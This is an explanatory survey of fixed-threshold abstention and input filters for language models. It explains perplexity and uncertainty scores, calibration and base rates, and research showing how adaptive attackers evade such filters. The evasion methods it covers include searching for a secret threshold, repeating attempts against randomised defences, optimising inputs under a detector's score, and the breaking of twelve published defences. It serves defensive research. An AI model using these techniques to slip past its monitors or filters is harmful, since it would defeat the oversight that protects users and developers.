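# Adaptive attackers against fixed-threshold abstention in language models

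## How a threshold decides when a language model should abstain

Fixed-threshold abstention is meant to stop a language model (a program that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) from acting on suspicious inputs or returning doubtful answers. Software computes a number for each input or answer, and the system abstains when that number passes a limit the developers chose in advance. It may abstain by refusing, blocking the message or handing the case to a person. Developers use the method to guard against both misuse and the model's own mistakes. The method has a persistent problem with adaptive attackers, who know or learn how the defence works and shape their inputs to keep the number within the limit.

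The idea is older than language models. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, trace it to C. K. Chow, who proposed in 1970 that a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, should make no prediction when it is uncertain. The rule fits on one line:

abstain on x if s(x) > t

Here x is the input or answer, s(x) is its score and t is the threshold. A higher score means x is more suspicious or uncertain. Some researchers score confidence instead and have the model answer when the score is high enough, which is the same rule with the sign reversed. The threshold is called fixed because developers choose t once, using past data, and do not change it afterward.

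### Tokens and perplexity

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are word pieces that often represent three or four characters, though very common sequences get their own token (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it writes by repeatedly picking from that distribution. One can use the same probabilities to grade a text that somebody else wrote by running the model over it and recording the probability the model gave to each token in the text.

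Perplexity turns those probabilities into a single score. For a text of N tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all the tokens and log is the natural logarithm. Take a text of four tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69, 2.30 and 0.92, their average is 1.38, and the exponential of 1.38 is about 4.0. That is the perplexity of a text in which every token had one chance in four. Now replace the last token with one that the model considers very unlikely, at 0.0001. The average rises to 3.45 and the perplexity to about 32.

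One odd token can change the score a lot, regardless of how it affects the meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example scored with the older model GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and "This film is goodd", with one typing error, has 1,045. A threshold of 500 would reject the misspelt sentence and accept the other two, which contradict each other.

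Long texts have the opposite problem, because averaging dilutes a short strange passage. Suppose 180 ordinary tokens have an average negative log-probability of 2, and 20 bizarre ones at the end average 9. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 15, compared with 7 without the tail, and many harmless prompts also score 15. Ten tokens from the tail, scored alone, have a perplexity of about 8,100. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) therefore tested a windowed filter alongside the plain one in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The windowed filter splits the prompt into chunks, ten tokens long in their main setting, and flags the prompt if any chunk scores too high.

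### Scores for the model's uncertainty

Other scores measure how unsure a model is of its own answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) lists about 35 of them, most of which are variations on a few ideas.

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. At each step it is −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens have half each. Averaging the entropy over all steps gives a score for the whole answer. This score can be high even when every likely answer states the same fact, because the model may spread its probability over different phrasings.

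Semantic entropy is the remedy that Farquhar and colleagues propose. Their program samples several answers to the same question (ten, in most of their experiments) and sorts them into clusters by meaning, putting two answers together when each logically implies the other. It then computes

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

where P(c | x) is the probability of meaning c, added up over all the sampled wordings that express it. Where the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each cluster serves instead. Ten different phrasings of "Paris" have an entropy of 2.30 if each phrasing counts separately, and zero if only meanings count. A real disagreement survives the clustering. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one; an even split of that kind scores 0.69.

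Agreement between samples gives a simpler uncertainty score, which is one minus the average similarity between the model's answer and other answers sampled for the same question. Another score is 100 minus the model's stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Both need only the model's replies, whereas token entropy needs probabilities that a provider may withhold. Sampling, however, multiplies the computation for every question.

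None of these scores is best on every task. They are usually compared by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, Kang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.84 for stated confidence on trivia questions but only 0.65 on school mathematics. P(True), the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is correct, did better on mathematics (0.83) than on trivia (0.77).

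### Suspicious inputs and doubtful answers

The same threshold rule can screen inputs for attacks or withhold doubtful answers, and the literature often conflates these two tasks. An input filter is meant to detect malicious intent, while an uncertainty filter estimates whether the model knows the answer. A model can be certain how to answer a harmful request but unsure about a harmless question on an obscure footballer.

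Tomani and colleagues tested how well one score can serve several purposes, using Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023. In versions trained on human feedback, semantic entropy separated right from wrong trivia answers well (AUROC 0.85) but was poor at spotting questions that have no answer (0.60). Counting hedge words such as "perhaps" was better at spotting unanswerable questions (0.75) but barely beat chance on the trivia answers (0.51).

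The plain log-likelihood of the answer was the best signal for detecting unsafe answers, with an AUROC of 0.99 on one set of provoking prompts and 0.78 on another. The same score was close to useless on a Llama 2 model without that training (0.54 and 0.43). A plausible explanation is that the trained model refuses so regularly that it assigns unsafe answers a low probability. If so, the score detects departures from the model's usual behavior, and its success on safety is weak evidence on whether uncertainty in general reveals an attack.

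### Setting the limit

Developers usually need only harmless examples to set the threshold t for an input filter. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Beyond AUROC*. The developer chooses a false positive budget α, the share of legitimate prompts they are willing to stop, then scores a calibration set of legitimate prompts and sets t at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a budget of 1%, t goes just below the ten highest scores. Because the calculation uses no attacks, it controls how many legitimate prompts the filter stops but not how many attacks it catches, which depends on chance and the quality of the score.

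Jain and colleagues instead set t at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that the filter would flag the strings an attack adds to such requests but not the requests themselves. Averaged over five models, the plain filter then flagged 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 9%. They judged the loss of about one benign query in ten untenable. Some of these false flags are inherent in using perplexity as the score. Code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out.

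Lowering t catches more attacks but also blocks more honest users. How severe this tradeoff is depends on how the scores are distributed near t, and a high AUROC can hide it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes ranking, where attacks need only score higher than harmless prompts overall, from deployment, where a filter must allow or block each prompt under a limit on false positives. Tehabsim and colleagues show how much results can differ between the two. One detector, which reads Llama 3's internal activity, had a mean AUROC of 0.96 over twelve families of attack prompts. It caught an average of 74% of attacks when false positives were limited to 5%, but only 17% when they were limited to 1%. The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that are impractical because they would block half of all legitimate traffic.

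Detection can drop very suddenly when the threshold is set to allow fewer false positives. On Llama 2, the same detector caught all of one attack family at a false positive rate of 7.6% but only 11% of it at 5.4%, because most of those attacks scored just under the threshold that gave the lower rate.

Filters for prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in material that a model reads, face the same trade-off. The methods compared in *From Detection to Decision* (2026) caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes two ready-made detectors. One flagged 4.2% of harmless texts but caught only 8% of indirect injections and none of the harmful requests. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

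When a threshold is meant to filter out doubtful answers, a setting called selective prediction, the calibration set has to include mistakes. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to tune the threshold, which is to pick a target error rate and then take the largest t at which the answers that pass stay within the target on the calibration set. Suppose the set holds ten answers, sorted from least to most uncertain, and the sixth, ninth and tenth are wrong. With a target of 20%, the system can return the first eight, one of which is wrong. With a target of 10%, it has to stop after the fifth, so coverage, the share of inputs it answers, falls from 80% to 50%.

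Error and coverage have to be considered together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Over all questions, the first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) but also fewer right ones (about 5% against 72%). These figures don't show which model is better at abstaining, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Comparing the models requires each one's curve of error against coverage, plotted by varying the threshold t over its whole range.

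In the Llama 2 tests, accuracy on trivia rose from 84.4% to 92.6% when the system withheld the most uncertain quarter of its answers. A threshold outside the model also lets the developer control coverage. Developers can instead train the model to abstain, but Zhang and colleagues found that changing the reward for abstaining had little effect on coverage in one such method. Coverage for three versions, each trained with a different reward, stayed within five percentage points of one another in eight of nine settings.

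### When attacks are rare

A false positive rate of 1% sounds strict. Whether it is depends on how many attacks there are to find.

Consider a service that receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter that detects 90% of malicious prompts with a false positive rate of 1%. The filter flags 90 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate prompts, which is 9,999. That makes 10,089 alarms, of which 90 are real, or fewer than one in a hundred. In general, if p is the share of malicious prompts, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real as

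p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

When p is tiny, f dominates the result.

| False positive rate | False alarms | All alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 190 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 100 | 90% |

The table overstates the filter's performance because it holds detection at 90% in every row. For a given score, the only way to lower f is to raise t, and a higher t lets more attacks through.

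*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. If intruders cause 20 of a day's million log records, a detector that catches all 20 still needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to have stopped caring about them by then. Test sets rarely show the problem because they are full of attacks. Attacks made up 88% of the pooled benchmark in *From Detection to Decision*, and on that mixture more than 99% of the alarms from the filter in the example above would be real.

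Developers of deployed filters therefore aim for false-alarm rates well below 1%. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measures detection at rates such as 0.1%, because harmless prompts far outnumber attempts to break a model's rules. Anthropic's filters for its Claude models, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), caused about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live traffic. In that system, a score above the first threshold sends the exchange to a second classifier rather than triggering a refusal, so a false alarm at the first stage does much less harm.

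False alarms are more disruptive for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, because a single task involves reading many tool outputs and one alarm may end it. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a detector that flagged 30% of harmless tool outputs would have stopped 69% of the tasks.

Withholding doubtful answers is easier in this respect because mistakes are common. The small models that Phillips and colleagues tested were wrong roughly 30% of the time. Among 1,000 such answers, a filter that catches 90% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 1% of right ones would withhold 270 wrong answers and 7 right ones.

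### Four premises

A fixed threshold takes little compute, can be explained in a sentence, and can be added to a model without retraining it. The argument for relying on one as a defence has four premises.

1. *Bad inputs score differently from ordinary ones.* The same has to hold for bad answers. Where the two groups overlap, no choice of t will separate them. There is good evidence for a difference in some cases: Jain and colleagues note that attack strings found by automated search tend to be gibberish, and answers that a model makes up tend to vary from sample to sample. But a model that has learned a falsehood will repeat it consistently, and Phillips and colleagues found many wrong answers with a semantic entropy near zero.

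2. *An attacker cannot change the score without spoiling the attack.* This premise has no work to do when the only worry is honest error, since a model's mistakes do not study the filter. For an input filter it carries most of the weight, and a calibration set of harmless prompts holds no information about it. Tehabsim and colleagues set the matter aside explicitly: their attacker submits published prompts and makes no adjustment for the detector.

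3. *A single input or answer is the right thing to score.* The function s(x) takes one x at a time. Whatever makes a request harmful must therefore be visible in that one request, without the messages that came before it or the use to which somebody later puts the reply.

4. *Inputs in use resemble the calibration set.* A budget of 1% describes the prompts on which the developers chose t. It carries over to next month's prompts only if those come from much the same mixture of people, languages and tasks, and the formal guarantees that statisticians can attach to a calibrated threshold depend on a condition of this kind.

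## What makes an attacker adaptive

An adaptive attacker moves second. The defender chooses a score and fixes t, and the attacker then looks for the most effective input that the filter will still accept. The attacker's problem is to

maximise p(x) over all x with s(x) ≤ t

where p(x) is the chance that x achieves the attacker's goal once it reaches the model. The threshold is now a constraint in the attacker's search. Call the highest success chance available under that constraint V(t). It depends on one input, the most effective one that scores t or less, so a filter can stop nearly every known attack and still leave V(t) high. The premise that an attacker cannot change the score without spoiling the attack comes down to the claim that V(t) is close to zero.

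Researchers formulated evasion as a constrained search well before language models were widely used. In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) describe an attacker who looks for the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier return a chosen label. They point out that people trying to remove hidden watermarks from images face the same problem.

Most tests of filters use static attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static from adaptive attackers by their contact with the target. A static attacker writes the injected text before the agent starts work and never queries the agent, while an adaptive attacker watches what the agent does and revises the text. A transferred attack falls in between. The attacker tunes it on a substitute model, which *SoK* (2025), a survey of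 attacks and defences, calls a surrogate, and then sends it to the real target. Some of the tuning may carry over if the two systems are alike, but the attacker has not fitted the attack to the target's threshold t.

Accidental bad inputs do not change in response to t. If 3% of past mistakes scored below t, about 3% of future ones probably will too, as long as the users and tasks stay much the same. This kind of estimate does not work for an adaptive attacker. If a filter catches 99% of a collection of attacks, an attacker who can test against it can find the 1% that get through and copy them.

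### A worked example

Suppose an attacker has three candidate attacks, and the defender has set t = 5.

| Candidate | Score | Chance of success if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.9 |
| B | 6 | 0.7 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 |

A static attacker sends attack A, which works best on an undefended model, and always fails. An adaptive attacker sends attack C and succeeds half the time. Testing only attack A would make the filter appear to cut attack success from 90% to zero, when it actually cuts it to 50%.

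Raising t to 7 would admit B. Lowering it to 2 would block all three, and the attacker would have to find a fourth. Real attackers have far more inputs to choose from, so the benefit of a stricter threshold depends on whether any effective input scores below 2. That benefit has to be weighed against the number of honest inputs that score above 2 and would also be blocked.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

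1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker who tries C ten times succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time. The filter raises the number of messages needed for a 99% chance of success from two, using A, to seven, using C.

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the attacker's success. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, against an adaptive attacker who planted instructions in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% each would have given 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The actual rates were probably lower because tasks differ in difficulty, and the attacker succeeds on the easy ones early, leaving the hard ones for later attempts. A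 hundred attempts still raised the success rate about thirteenfold, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

### Knowledge and feedback

How close an attacker gets to V(t) depends on what they know beforehand and what they learn from each attempt.

An attacker who knows all the parameters, including the scoring model and t, can compute s(x) on their own machine and send only inputs that will pass, so the defender's logs contain no failed attempts. An attacker who knows only the method, such as that the filter uses perplexity, can rank candidates with a similar public model and favour those with low scores. An attacker who knows neither can still vary the input and keep whatever gets through.

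Security engineers usually assume the worst about what an attacker knows, a custom that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. He et al. follow this custom by letting their attacker know every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. Turning such knowledge into an attack has become easier. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes AI coding assistants that read the code of three prompt-injection defences, worked out their hidden assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

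The feedback an attacker gets is separate from what it knows about the system. Some systems return the score, while others show only whether they accepted the input. An attacker that sees the score can tell that a change has helped even while the filter is still blocking the message. For example, lowering A from 9 to 7 is progress, even though both versions fail at t = 5. An accept-or-reject reply hides this progress, but the main effect is to make the search longer. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a second language model as its attacker. This model reads the target's replies and rewrites its request, and it needs only the ability to send messages.

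In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute report that an automated attack got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5 using only information about whether each query was flagged. The attack took 660,000 queries against the classifiers and 800,000 against the GPT-5 filter. They ran it from accounts that were exempt from bans, and they advise providers to monitor queries in batches because such a long search triggers many flags.

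### Keeping the threshold secret

Publishing the method and hiding only the threshold t gives weak protection, because every reply narrows the range in which t can lie. If the filter rejects an input that scores 6, the attacker knows that t is below 6. Each well-chosen query can halve the remaining range, so ten queries can cut it to about a thousandth of its original width. Quiring and colleagues describe this kind of line search as the standard answer to yes-or-no feedback.

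The attacker may not need to search. With a false positive budget of 1%, t is near the 99th percentile of scores for ordinary prompts, and anyone with a collection of such prompts and a similar scoring model can estimate it. An attacker who knows nothing about t can still aim for a low score, which in the example means choosing C.

Keeping a rule secret works for less time when attackers share what they learn. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, simulated people who alter their data to win approval from an automated rule, such as one that screens for credit card fraud. A hidden fixed rule did well at first, often better than a disclosed one. The simulated applicants then pooled reports of their outcomes, 5% of which were wrong. On the fraud data, the hidden rule's accuracy fell within 100 reports to what it would have been if everyone had known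 the rule from the start.

### Randomising the threshold

The defender could instead draw a new threshold t at random for each message. The attacker would then maximise p(x) multiplied by the probability that t is at least s(x).

If t is 2, 5 or 8 with equal probability for the same three candidates, C gets past the filter two times in three, so a single attempt succeeds 33% of the time instead of 50%. This helps the defender against a single attempt, but over ten attempts C still has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. B, which a fixed threshold of 5 would always block, now gets past one time in three and has a 93% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. The random threshold also harms honest users, because a message that scores 3 is blocked a third of the time for no reason they can see.

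An attacker can beat a randomised defence by repeating the same attack until it succeeds. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If the defence handles an attack correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.95, fifty attempts give the attacker a 92% chance of at least one success. A deterministic defence gives the same answer every time, so resending the same input gains nothing. The researchers tested the argument on an image classifier that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote of the resulting predictions. A version that reused the same noise each time was more robust to repeated attempts at every setting they tried.

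Randomness is more effective against an attacker who is still searching for the boundary, because one rejection no longer shows which side of t an input is on. The attacker has to repeat queries and average the results. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) measures the effect on image classifiers that return randomly rescaled scores. An attacker who averaged five or ten queries at a time reached success rates of 70% to 80% against older noise-based defences. Random rescaling cut the attacker's success by at least about 45%, and widening the random range forced the attacker to average over more queries.

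An attacker does not always need to average over a defence's random choices. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that even an enormous number of possible random choices may not make an attack much harder, because an input that works for a moderate number of them often works for the rest. For example, an input that scores below the lowest possible value of a random threshold t passes every time.

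Geary and Gouk are more favourable to randomness, and prove that the best random mixture of rules is never worse than the best single rule. On three datasets, mixing two rules raised accuracy by up to 8, 13 and 15 percentage points. The gain appeared only when gaming the rule was moderately difficult. When it was easy, both approaches did no better than chance. Their result is compatible with the Nag Factor because their applicants face one decision each and are penalised for every change they make, whereas Lucas and colleagues assume retries carry no penalty. Prompting a chatbot is usually closer to the second situation. The mixtures also worked best when gaming the two rules required different changes to the input. A random threshold on a single score benefits less from this, since an input that passes the strictest threshold passes them all.

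*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows that the best overall outcome, counting the effort that deserving applicants waste on manipulation, can require a random rule. But random rules are unstable without commitment, because once people have adapted to one, its owner would do better by switching to another.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

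*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences for language models against attackers who tailored their attacks to each defence. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules, and the others are meant to stop prompt injection. The team had four families of attack to choose from:

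- gradient methods, which use the model's internals to work out which changes would help
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on its own successes and failures
- evolutionary search, in which a language model proposes variations and a program keeps the promising ones
- people

For each defence, the researchers picked the attack methods they thought most likely to work. They deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power, so their results don't settle whether an attack that needs a lot of it should count against a defence.

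Defences that rely on extra instructions to the model did badly. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, let through as few as 1% of the static attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Training the model on examples of attacks did not help much either. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained in this way, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with the search attack.

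Four of the twelve defences are learned detectors, the kind closest to fixed-threshold abstention. Each uses a learned score for its confidence that a text is an attack, and flags the text when the score passes a threshold. The attacker could see both the score and the flag, and had up to 800 queries per task. The results below are with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

| Detector | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
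|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The detectors slowed the attacker down. On tasks where the attack eventually worked, the median number of queries rose from 13 to between 21 and 46. With PIGuard, the attack never worked on 29% of tasks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that these small signs of robustness would remain if developers tuned the detectors to an acceptable false positive rate. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag real ones.

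The results also depended on the model. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no detector and 49% with PIGuard, while the static attack never succeeded. If that model had been tested only with the static attack, it would have had a perfect score with any detector or with none.

The defence MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions anyway. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without being told how it worked, and 95% of the time with a full description. Most of the attack's success came from trying many variations, and keeping the design secret would have prevented only a modest part of it.

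The human attackers were more successful still. More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence, but they could watch how the agent acted on what they submitted. They beat every challenge. People succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

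That comparison needs care because it sets a crowd against one run of a program. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Most submissions also failed. In the PromptGuard challenge, between 1% and 24% worked, depending on the model. The 100% figure measures what a persistent crowd can do, so it is right for a public service that anyone can query but less suited to a system that one employee might misuse.

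Nasr and colleagues consider detectors "useful—but limited" as one part of a defence, since they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. The team objects to treating a low score on a static benchmark as proof of robustness. Carlini and David Wagner had reached a similar conclusion in 2017 after studying detectors for manipulated images.

### Replies and repeat tests in 2026

Later tests have confirmed the gap between static and adaptive attacks, though its size varies. *AttriGuard* (2026) adapted the search program from Nasr and colleagues, gave it a description of how each defence worked, and allowed 200 queries on each of 61 AgentDojo tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the attack success rate rose from 5% under static attack to 52% against PIGuard, and from 0% to 82% against MELON. With 500 queries, the adaptive rates rose to 57% and 90%.

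He and colleagues found a smaller gap when they compared the strongest static attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the adaptive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher. Even these figures may overstate the difference, because they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases that they had selected as vulnerable. However, their static baseline was already high, since it used the worst result for the defence from several fixed attacks.

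Their explanation for the gap also applies to thresholds. If a filter checks only the text an attacker has written, the attacker can keep the same goal and change whatever the filter measures. They instead trained a model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot edit. Each of six adaptive attacks then succeeded less than 10% of the time. AttriGuard also checks actions. It reruns each step with the commanding language removed from outside text, and blocks any action the agent no longer takes. The adaptive search succeeded against it 7% of the time on Gemini and 10% on Llama. The team also tried the larger budget on Gemini, and it made no difference. Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a certain website, which could pass for a reasonable part of the user's task.

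Both teams tested their own defences, as the developers of the twelve broken ones had. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small independent test. They accept that text filters give no guarantee, but point out that this doesn't mean the filters always fail. They attacked Progent, another group's system that enforces rules on which actions an agent may take. Progent cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed around its rules did no better, at 2.6%. They used one handwritten attack template and a fairly weak 7-billion-parameter model, and say a stronger, optimised attack remains to be tried.

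## What the detection of adversarial images taught

Years before chatbots had filters, image-recognition researchers found that defenses performed worse against adaptive attacks than against static ones. They too built threshold detectors, and attackers learned to evade them. They also proved a theorem relating how well a detector can perform to how well a classifier can.

### From correcting images to rejecting them

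An adversarial image is a picture that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers measure it as the distance between the original and altered pictures, treating each as a list of pixel values. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the lists, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. A common limit on the L∞ distance is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale that runs from 0 to 255.

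An attacker with white-box access can find such images by calculus. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used an attack that tries to

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term keeps the altered image x′ close to the original x. The second, ℓ, stays high until the classifier gives its highest score to the label the attacker wants. The constant c sets the balance between the two. The attack starts from the original and takes many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the total fastest.

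The first defences tried to classify adversarial images correctly, and by 2017 none had succeeded. Detection looked easier, because a system that can reject an image does not have to work out what it shows. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) that adversarial images come from a different distribution than natural ones, so a statistical test can find them. Their test picked out batches of 10 to 100 images that contained adversarial examples. The case for thresholds has the same first premise, that bad inputs score differently from ordinary ones.

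Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, including Grosse's. They used two standard collections of small images: MNIST, which holds greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which holds colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Their stronger attack was not designed to evade the statistical test, but the test still could not distinguish 100 adversarial digits from 100 natural ones. On CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images.

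Another detector did separate natural from adversarial images on MNIST, but mostly because of how the dataset was built. It looked for unusual weight on an image's minor components, the patterns that contribute least to the variation between natural images. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels. MNIST digits are centred in a larger frame, so these pixels are almost always exactly zero in natural images, and the attack raised them slightly. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border. An attacker on MNIST could have removed the difference by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

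### A threshold on likelihood

Two of the ten detectors, both by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, closely resemble the scores developers now use on language models. One sets a threshold on likelihood and the other on uncertainty.

The likelihood detector uses the output of the classifier's last hidden layer, a list of numbers h(x) that summarises what the network has extracted from the image. It compares this summary with those of the training images that carry the same label:

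K(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(z)‖² / σ² )

where the sum runs over those n training images z, and σ sets how near counts as near. The method is called kernel density estimation. An image that lies close to many familiar examples gets a high K, and the detector rejects any image whose K falls below a limit. Taking −log K(x) as the score gives the usual form of the rule.

On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even against an attack that was not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with the closest adversarial image they could find, and the adversarial image had the higher likelihood 80% of the time. In those cases, any likelihood threshold that rejected the adversarial image would also reject the original.

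On MNIST the likelihood did separate unadapted attacks from natural digits, so the attackers added a term to their objective that penalised any image with a lower likelihood than the median training image. The new attack evaded the detector, but the average L2 distance from the original rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start to notice something wrong with the digits. An attacker who built a substitute detector from a separate 5% of the training images did just as well as one who knew the detector's exact data.

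### A threshold on uncertainty

Feinman's second detector runs the classifier many times on the same image and measures how much the answers vary. Each run uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. If F₁(x), …, F_L(x) are the lists of class probabilities from L runs, the score is

U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖Fᵢ(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) · Σ Fᵢ(x) ‖²

which is the variance of each class probability, added up over the classes. Suppose there are two classes. If every run gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0. If half the runs are certain of the first class and half are certain of the second, the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Disagreement between sampled answers plays the same part in uncertainty scores for language models.

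The dropout detector caught 75% of adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack took no account of it. Carlini and Wagner then tried an adaptive attack, reusing an objective that had already beaten several of the other detectors. The dropout detector still caught 60% of the resulting images.

The problem was in the attack's objective. The uncertainty score depends on probabilities that can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c balanced the two parts of the objective, and the search rarely made progress. Carlini and Wagner dropped the uncertainty score from the objective. They sampled a set of networks, each with its own fixed dropout pattern, and searched for an image to which all of them gave the same wrong label. When the networks agree, the variance is low, so the attack does not need to minimize it separately. The new attack succeeded 98% of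 the time.

The attack also had to change the images more. On MNIST the average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people can see the change. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the change remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner thought this was the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, and they named randomisation as the most promising direction for later work.

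The two adaptive attempts differed only in their objective; the defence and the attacker's knowledge of it were the same. If the team had stopped after the first, it would have reported that an uncertainty threshold stops most adaptive attacks. The measured success rate of any attack is only a lower bound on V(t), the best success rate possible under the threshold, and a poorly designed attack can leave that bound far too low.

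### When the adaptive test is itself too weak

Testing against adaptive attacks spread quickly. Almost no proposed defences came with such a test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then used existing techniques to circumvent all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from leading conferences. Almost all of these defences had passed an adaptive test, but the original testers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how the new one differed.

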